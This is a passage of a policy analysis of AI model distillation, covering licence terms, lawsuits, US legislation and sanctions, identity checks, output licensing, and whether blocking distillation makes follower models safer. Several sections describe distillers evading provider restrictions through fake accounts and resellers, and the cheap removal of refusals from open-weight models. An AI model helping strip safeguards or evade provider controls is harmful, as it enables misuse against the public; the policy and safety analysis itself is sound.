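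These licences rarely deal with the student's safety behaviour. OpenAI's usage policies cover students made through its own service. Gemma's terms come closest to setting a safety condition that also applies to the student. They restrict what people may do with the student, but don't require its developer to test whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Published reports about Apple's deal don't describe any safety conditions, though a private contract could contain them.

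### What the bans do to researchers

A ban on training on outputs can discourage a university even when it is hard to enforce against a large competitor. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, an early student model, on an OpenAI model's answers in 2023 and restricted it to academic use, partly because of OpenAI's terms. The software company Databricks chose a more expensive approach, having more than 5,000 of its employees help write Dolly, the instruction dataset used in the template experiments, so that companies could train on it commercially without depending on ChatGPT's answers.

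Much of the harm from these bans comes from uncertainty about what they cover. OpenAI doesn't define "compete" in its consumer terms, so a researcher can't easily tell whether releasing a free model for studying refusals would count as competing. A large developer can pay lawyers to judge the risk, but a doctoral student will probably choose a different teacher model. Henderson and Lemley report that companies have accused researchers of distillation after they published unwelcome results. They also criticise Llama 3.2's ban on circumventing safety measures because it makes no exception for good-faith research. A study of how easily a student model loses its refusals might have to break such a rule.

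Unenforceable terms can deter people who take them seriously while doing little to stop a company that uses false accounts. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes penalties for companies that use such terms.

### The charge of inconsistency

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking, and defend this as fair use. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in the companies forbidding others to train on their models' outputs. The comparison is awkward for the companies because writers hold copyright in their books and articles, while the companies probably have none in those outputs.

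The companies reply that they object to deception. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to fake accounts and evasion of its regional restrictions. The White House makes a similar distinction. Johnson reported that Kratsios praised legitimate distillation in the same post where he accused Moonshot of covert distillation.

A ruling in a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, which the company later settled, gives this reply some support. In June 2025, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. If courts treated distillation the same way, they would penalize the use of false accounts and allow the training. But the comparison doesn't justify the terms, which also forbid honest customers with verified accounts from training a competing model.

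The companies can also argue that distillation harms the teacher's owner more directly than ordinary training harms an author, since the student competes for the same customers. A federal judge accepted a similar argument in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), ruling that training a legal search tool on the editorial notes of its competitor, Westlaw, wasn't fair use. Ross appealed. The case is of limited help to providers because Westlaw's notes were written by people and had copyright.

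AI companies' defences against scraping lawsuits may make their own bans harder to enforce. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, claiming among other things that Anthropic had scraped users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. If Anthropic defeats such a claim by arguing that copyright law overrides the contract, a distiller can use the same argument against Anthropic.

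## What should governments do about training on a rival's outputs?

Contract and fraud claims give a provider little power over a developer abroad, so American AI companies have pressed the US government to make copying harder. It has responded with accusations, advice and talks with China. By mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed a law on distillation, and the government had not put any company on its export blacklist for it.

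### What Washington has done so far

The White House set out its position on 23 April in NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which quotes the memorandum's commitments, the administration promises to tell American AI companies who is distilling their models and how, to help them coordinate, and to develop best practices with them. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but does not commit to any penalty.

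The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), introduced in Congress on 15 April, sets out a more detailed plan, The Next Web reports. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify the organisations that had extracted capabilities from American models and whoever had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress, and update its findings every year for three years. The officials who manage the Entity List, the export blacklist, would have to vote on whether to add each organisation. The president could also freeze the attackers' assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

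Just Security expects these assessments to show how much each developer relies on distillation, which nobody outside the companies can measure now. This information would be valuable even if no penalty followed.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | 15 April | Assessments, a public list, optional sanctions | A House committee approved it unanimously on 22 April; not law by mid-November |
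| NSTM-4 | 23 April | Information sharing and best practices | In effect, without penalties |
| Talks in Chengdu | July | US warning about intellectual-property theft | No firm Chinese commitment |
| Advisory by three US agencies | 8 September | Names six Chinese companies and recommends defences | Advice only |
| Bill for NIST guidance | 22 October | Federal guidance on distillation attacks and a meeting of industry on cyber defence | Proposed |

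The October bill has sponsors from both parties, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

H.R. 8283 could become law as part of the annual defence bill. By 15 October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The effect of the Senate version's clause on "derivative models" will depend on how the final text defines the term. Thinking Machines, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The clause would cover Inkling if the definition included training on a model's outputs, but not if it were limited to retrained copies of a model's weights. The broader definition could also reach any American company that had used a Chinese model to write some of its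 training data.

No company appears to be on the Entity List because of distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, wrote in mid-October that the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over it. A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to do so. According to Anthropic, two of the companies that distilled Claude did so despite already being on the list for other reasons. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 over its links to China's military modernisation.

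### China's position

AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials at the talks in Chengdu defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but this is a small concession because a model's answers probably don't count as anyone's intellectual property. China could agree that fake accounts are wrong and still deny that anything was stolen.

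American negotiators might get further by asking Beijing to shut down resellers. CNAS found them advertising openly on the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Xianyu, where the leading seller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions. It also cites a Beijing newspaper's suggestion in 2023 that a similar trade in ChatGPT access might be illegal in China. Beijing could therefore close these shops without giving up its defence of distillation, though doing so would also cut off many programmers who only want to use Claude.

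### Sanctions

American exporters need a licence to supply a company on the Entity List. Listing a developer would hurt its reputation and its supply of American technology. But the Commerce Department doesn't currently apply these export rules to model access through an API, so a listing might not stop an American company from giving the developer access to its models. CNAS wants Congress to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683). Even then, it would be hard to shut out a developer that buys access through resellers under false names.

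Blocking sanctions under IEEPA would do far more damage, because they would cut a company off from American payments and hosting. CNAS proposes using them first against resellers and forbidding American companies to sell AI services to the developers involved. The government would freeze the developers' own assets only if they continued. A Just Security article favours a similar escalation, but its author works at the Law Reform Institute and CNAS drew on the institute's analysis, so the agreement adds little independent support.

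How well sanctions deter a company from distilling depends on how much stopping would lower its risk of being sanctioned. Suppose that distillation is worth $50 million to a developer and that sanctions would cost it $400 million. If it faces a 40% chance of sanctions while it distils and 5% once it stops, stopping saves it an expected $140 million. If it expects a 30% chance even after stopping, perhaps because it has military customers, stopping saves only $40 million, which is less than distillation is worth, so it will carry on. The government therefore has to make clear what a company can do to avoid sanctions. This is a good argument for the optional sanctions in H.R. 8283, which the president could withhold in return for commitments that the US can verify.

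Sanctions would also affect Americans. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report of 20 November with the House select committee on China, that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. Just Security concedes that blocking a Chinese developer would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on its models, and recommends exemptions and time to wind down.

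IEEPA also bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials". A federal judge relied on that exemption in 2020 to block part of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. A company could make the same argument about downloading a sanctioned developer's weights. A ban on selling live access to American models would probably be safer in court, because it would restrict a service.

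### Identity checks for APIs and resellers

Governments could require companies that sell access to models to verify who their large customers are, much as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. A rule for model access could also cover routing services.

A threshold based on each account's usage would miss a lot of distillation, because operators can spread their requests across many accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators came through about 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer can send more than that. The rule would have to treat accounts with shared owners or payment details as one customer, and require resellers to identify their own large buyers.

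Checks are also less effective against people who use stolen identities, and an American rule doesn't bind a reseller in Hong Kong. Lawsuits also have difficulty reaching people abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. CNAS reports that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

Honest customers would lose some privacy if they had to prove their identity. Someone who asks a model about a banned political party has good reason not to hand over a passport, so a sensible rule would exempt ordinary individual use.

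### Legal cover for sharing information

Competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. According to Just Security, narrow sharing about distillation would probably be lawful, but company lawyers have to examine it case by case, which slows the sharing down. Just Security and CNAS both recommend that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance modelled on the agencies' 2014 joint statement, which concluded that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Congress created a legal exemption for that kind of sharing a year later.

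CNAS raises a separate obstacle, the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and accounts. Guidance could explain how the Act's existing exceptions apply to distillation, but couldn't add new ones.

Clearer guidance would cost little and wouldn't directly restrict anyone's access. But if one provider wrongly put a competing start-up on a shared list of suspicious customers, every large provider might shut it out within hours. Guidance should therefore limit sharing to technical signs of fraud, and customers need a way to appeal. Choosing members could also be awkward, because CNAS wants xAI to join the Frontier Model Forum's work on distillation, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models.

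### Relying on company defences

Governments could also leave the problem to the providers. There is some evidence that providers' defences have slowed a competitor. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Zhipu was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. One unnamed person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. New American limits on overseas computing power could delay the model further. Zhipu did release a smaller model that week, GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models several times its size.

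Governments should consider the side effects of some defences before encouraging them. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A hospital or safety researcher suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas an honest customer whose request is blocked at least knows that something went wrong. Since false alarms can outnumber real cases, regulators should prefer restrictions that customers can see and contest.

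### An output licence

Governments could also promote licences to train on a model's outputs. CNAS notes that OpenRouter, a routing service, already lets customers limit their requests to models whose developers permit distillation. Software can therefore handle the permissions, but pricing the licences is harder.

The student's developer would normally pay, since it benefits. Suppose a competitor wants 20 billion tokens of a teacher's answers. At $10 per million tokens, ordinary access would cost $200,000, far less than the sales the provider might lose. These figures and the others below are invented.

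| Buyer | Value of the licence to the buyer | Sales the provider expects to lose | Would they agree a price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct competitor | $12 million | $30 million | No |
| Maker of a scheduling tool for hospitals | $3 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| University studying refusals | $50,000 | Almost none | Yes, if the paperwork is cheap |

A voluntary scheme would therefore suit researchers and makers of specialised products, but rarely a direct competitor. A statutory licence would require the provider to sell at a rate set by law. Since 1909, such a licence has let American musicians record a song that someone else has released if they pay the legal rate.

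In the example, no rate would satisfy both the provider and its competitor. The provider would need $1,500 per million tokens to cover its losses, while the competitor would pay at most $600. At $1,500, a university that wanted 100 million tokens would owe $150,000, three times what the tokens were worth to it. A workable scheme would need different rates for different uses.

The comparison with music also fails because a songwriter has copyright in a song, while an AI provider probably has none in its model's answers. To make developers who have no contract with the provider pay for training on published answers, Congress would have to create a new right over machine-written text. A less drastic law could require providers to offer licences to any developer that passed a safety check, without changing anyone else's legal position. Under either law, authors whose books were used to train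 the teacher model would probably ask for a share of the fees.

A licence could also set safety conditions for the student.

| Condition on the student | How to check it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous requests and answers similar harmless ones | Private tests before release, both in conversation and on agent tasks | Later training can undo refusals, so the tests need repeating |
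| Learns nothing from material on hacking or dangerous biology | Inspection of training records, compared with the provider's sales logs | General coding skill still improves hacking |
| Passes a stricter test before anyone publishes its weights | Tests that include an attempt to train the refusals away | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Gets a correction when the provider reports a fault in the teacher | A new test after a deadline | Users may keep old copies |

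The duty to correct faults would be a real advantage over unauthorised distillation, where the provider can't warn a developer it doesn't know about.

The tests would have to be large. Suppose a licence allows unsafe answers to at most 5% of dangerous requests. A student model that actually gives unsafe answers to 8% would pass a test of 100 requests about 18% of the time, but would almost never pass one of 1,000. The provider shouldn't run the inspections, because it would see a competitor's training data. A government body such as CAISI, or a private auditor that both sides accept, could run them instead.

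Licensing would do little to stop the campaigns that Anthropic describes, because a Chinese developer can buy cheap access from a reseller and so would have little reason to admit American inspectors. It would mainly help honest developers who now either avoid training on closed models' outputs or take a legal risk by doing so.

### The case for restricting access

Supporters of restriction rely most on the national security argument. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. CNAS adds that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. If distillation helps developers reach such abilities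 sooner, stopping it would give defenders more time.

Restricting distillation may not help governments much. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that ending the distillation campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, since DeepSeek and Moonshot also do serious engineering of their own. Just Security also cites research suggesting that sanctions on individual companies can't easily stop distilled skills from spreading among Chinese developers. A delay of several months can still be useful if companies use it to fix vulnerable software, so there is a case for restriction even if it only slows Chinese progress.

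The economic argument is that developers won't pay for frontier models if competitors can copy them cheaply. A sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. For example, a model that cost $1 billion to develop and earned $200 million a month until a competitor caught up would bring in $1.4 billion with a seven-month lead, but only $800 million with a four-month lead. In practice, income doesn't stop when a competitor catches up, because many customers stay for reliability, support or security. AI companies also reject much the same argument when authors make it about books.

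NSTM-4 makes the argument about lost safeguards, claiming that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models (quoted by ASIS International). Some developers may want to do this, but public evidence doesn't show that it is the usual aim, and a student model can end up with weak safeguards without anyone deliberately removing them. Restricting distillation could still reduce misuse by delaying a powerful model, but this repeats the national security argument.

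### The case against

Fedasiuk's main objection to a general ban is that nobody could enforce it, because any legitimate customer can turn answers into training data. He adds that a ban would protect two or three leading companies and disadvantage every other developer. Incumbents would keep distilling their own models while newcomers paid people to write the same kind of data. Supporters of H.R. 8283 can reply that the bill punishes unauthorised extraction by organisations linked to "countries of concern" and wouldn't apply to an American start-up. But providers' terms already forbid that start-up from using their outputs to train a competing model, and new government measures against distillation could lead providers to enforce those terms more strictly.

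Research could suffer in a similar way. A team studying how student models inherit refusals sends thousands of similar, often alarming prompts, as a distiller might. If the provider closes the team's account, a formal exemption helps only if the team can get it reopened quickly. An approved route for researchers, with visible reasoning where they need it, would answer most of this objection, and providers could set one up without a new law.

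Open models are harder to protect. American companies use Chinese ones because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and sanctions could make that use legally risky. The House Homeland Security Committee counters that depending on them now will cost more later, citing the $5 billion programme Congress funded to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks. Its first recommendation is to build a competitive American alternative, which would reduce that dependence without a ban.

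Fedasiuk would sanction industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. This seems the best approach, because investigators can prove fraud from accounts and payments without showing what a finished model learned. It also leaves honest competitors free to distil wherever a licence allows it. However, it wouldn't cover every case providers complain about. For example, SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and a buyer may not have deceived anyone.

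### Would blocking distillation make followers' models safer?

Restricting training on a rival's outputs could reduce safety by removing a teacher model that refuses dangerous requests, but it could also improve safety by delaying the skills that make a model dangerous.

Losing access to the teacher model probably matters little for safety in the campaigns that providers have described, since training on code and reasoning passes on few refusals and may weaken those the student model already has. A developer without access to Claude can still use open safety data and published rules. Blocking access therefore deprives a developer of much more capability than safety behaviour.

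The balance could be different for a student that did learn its teacher's refusals. Suppose a follower matches the leader on some dangerous skill four months later with distillation and seven months later without it. Assume also that misuse continues at a steady rate until society has a defence, and that without distillation the follower's model would refuse nothing.

| Danger | Defence ready after | Months of exposure with distillation | Months without it | Share of misuse that refusals must prevent to make up for the earlier start |
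|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on existing software flaws | 12 months | 8 | 5 | 37.5% |
| A biological threat that is slow to defend against | 60 months | 56 | 53 | 5.4% |

A three-month delay removes much of a short period of danger but little of a long one. For software flaws, inherited refusals would have to prevent more than a third of misuse to outweigh the delay. That is unlikely with an open-weight model, since the House Homeland Security Committee says removing safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. For the biological threat, refusals that stopped only careless or impulsive users might outweigh the delay. Even so, this comparison overstates the benefit of inherited refusals, because a follower can add its own.

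A blocked developer might also switch to a teacher with weaker safeguards, as Zhipu's staff allegedly did. An older teacher passes on less skill, but it may answer dangerous questions that a newer model would refuse. A block would therefore improve safety less if only one or two providers took part.

Hansen argues that restriction would give the United States time to develop its own models safely. It might, but none of the measures described here requires anyone to use the time that way, and American developers would still be racing one another.

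Providers could also help other developers make their models more cautious, without passing on much skill, by publishing a large set of clear refusals to dangerous requests and helpful answers to similar but harmless ones. The experiments on refusals suggest that student models need both kinds of example to learn when to refuse, and such a set would do very little for a model's coding ability. Later training could undo the refusals, but most people use a model as its developer releases it. For them, a follower's model could become more cautious even if its developer had no access to Claude or GPT.
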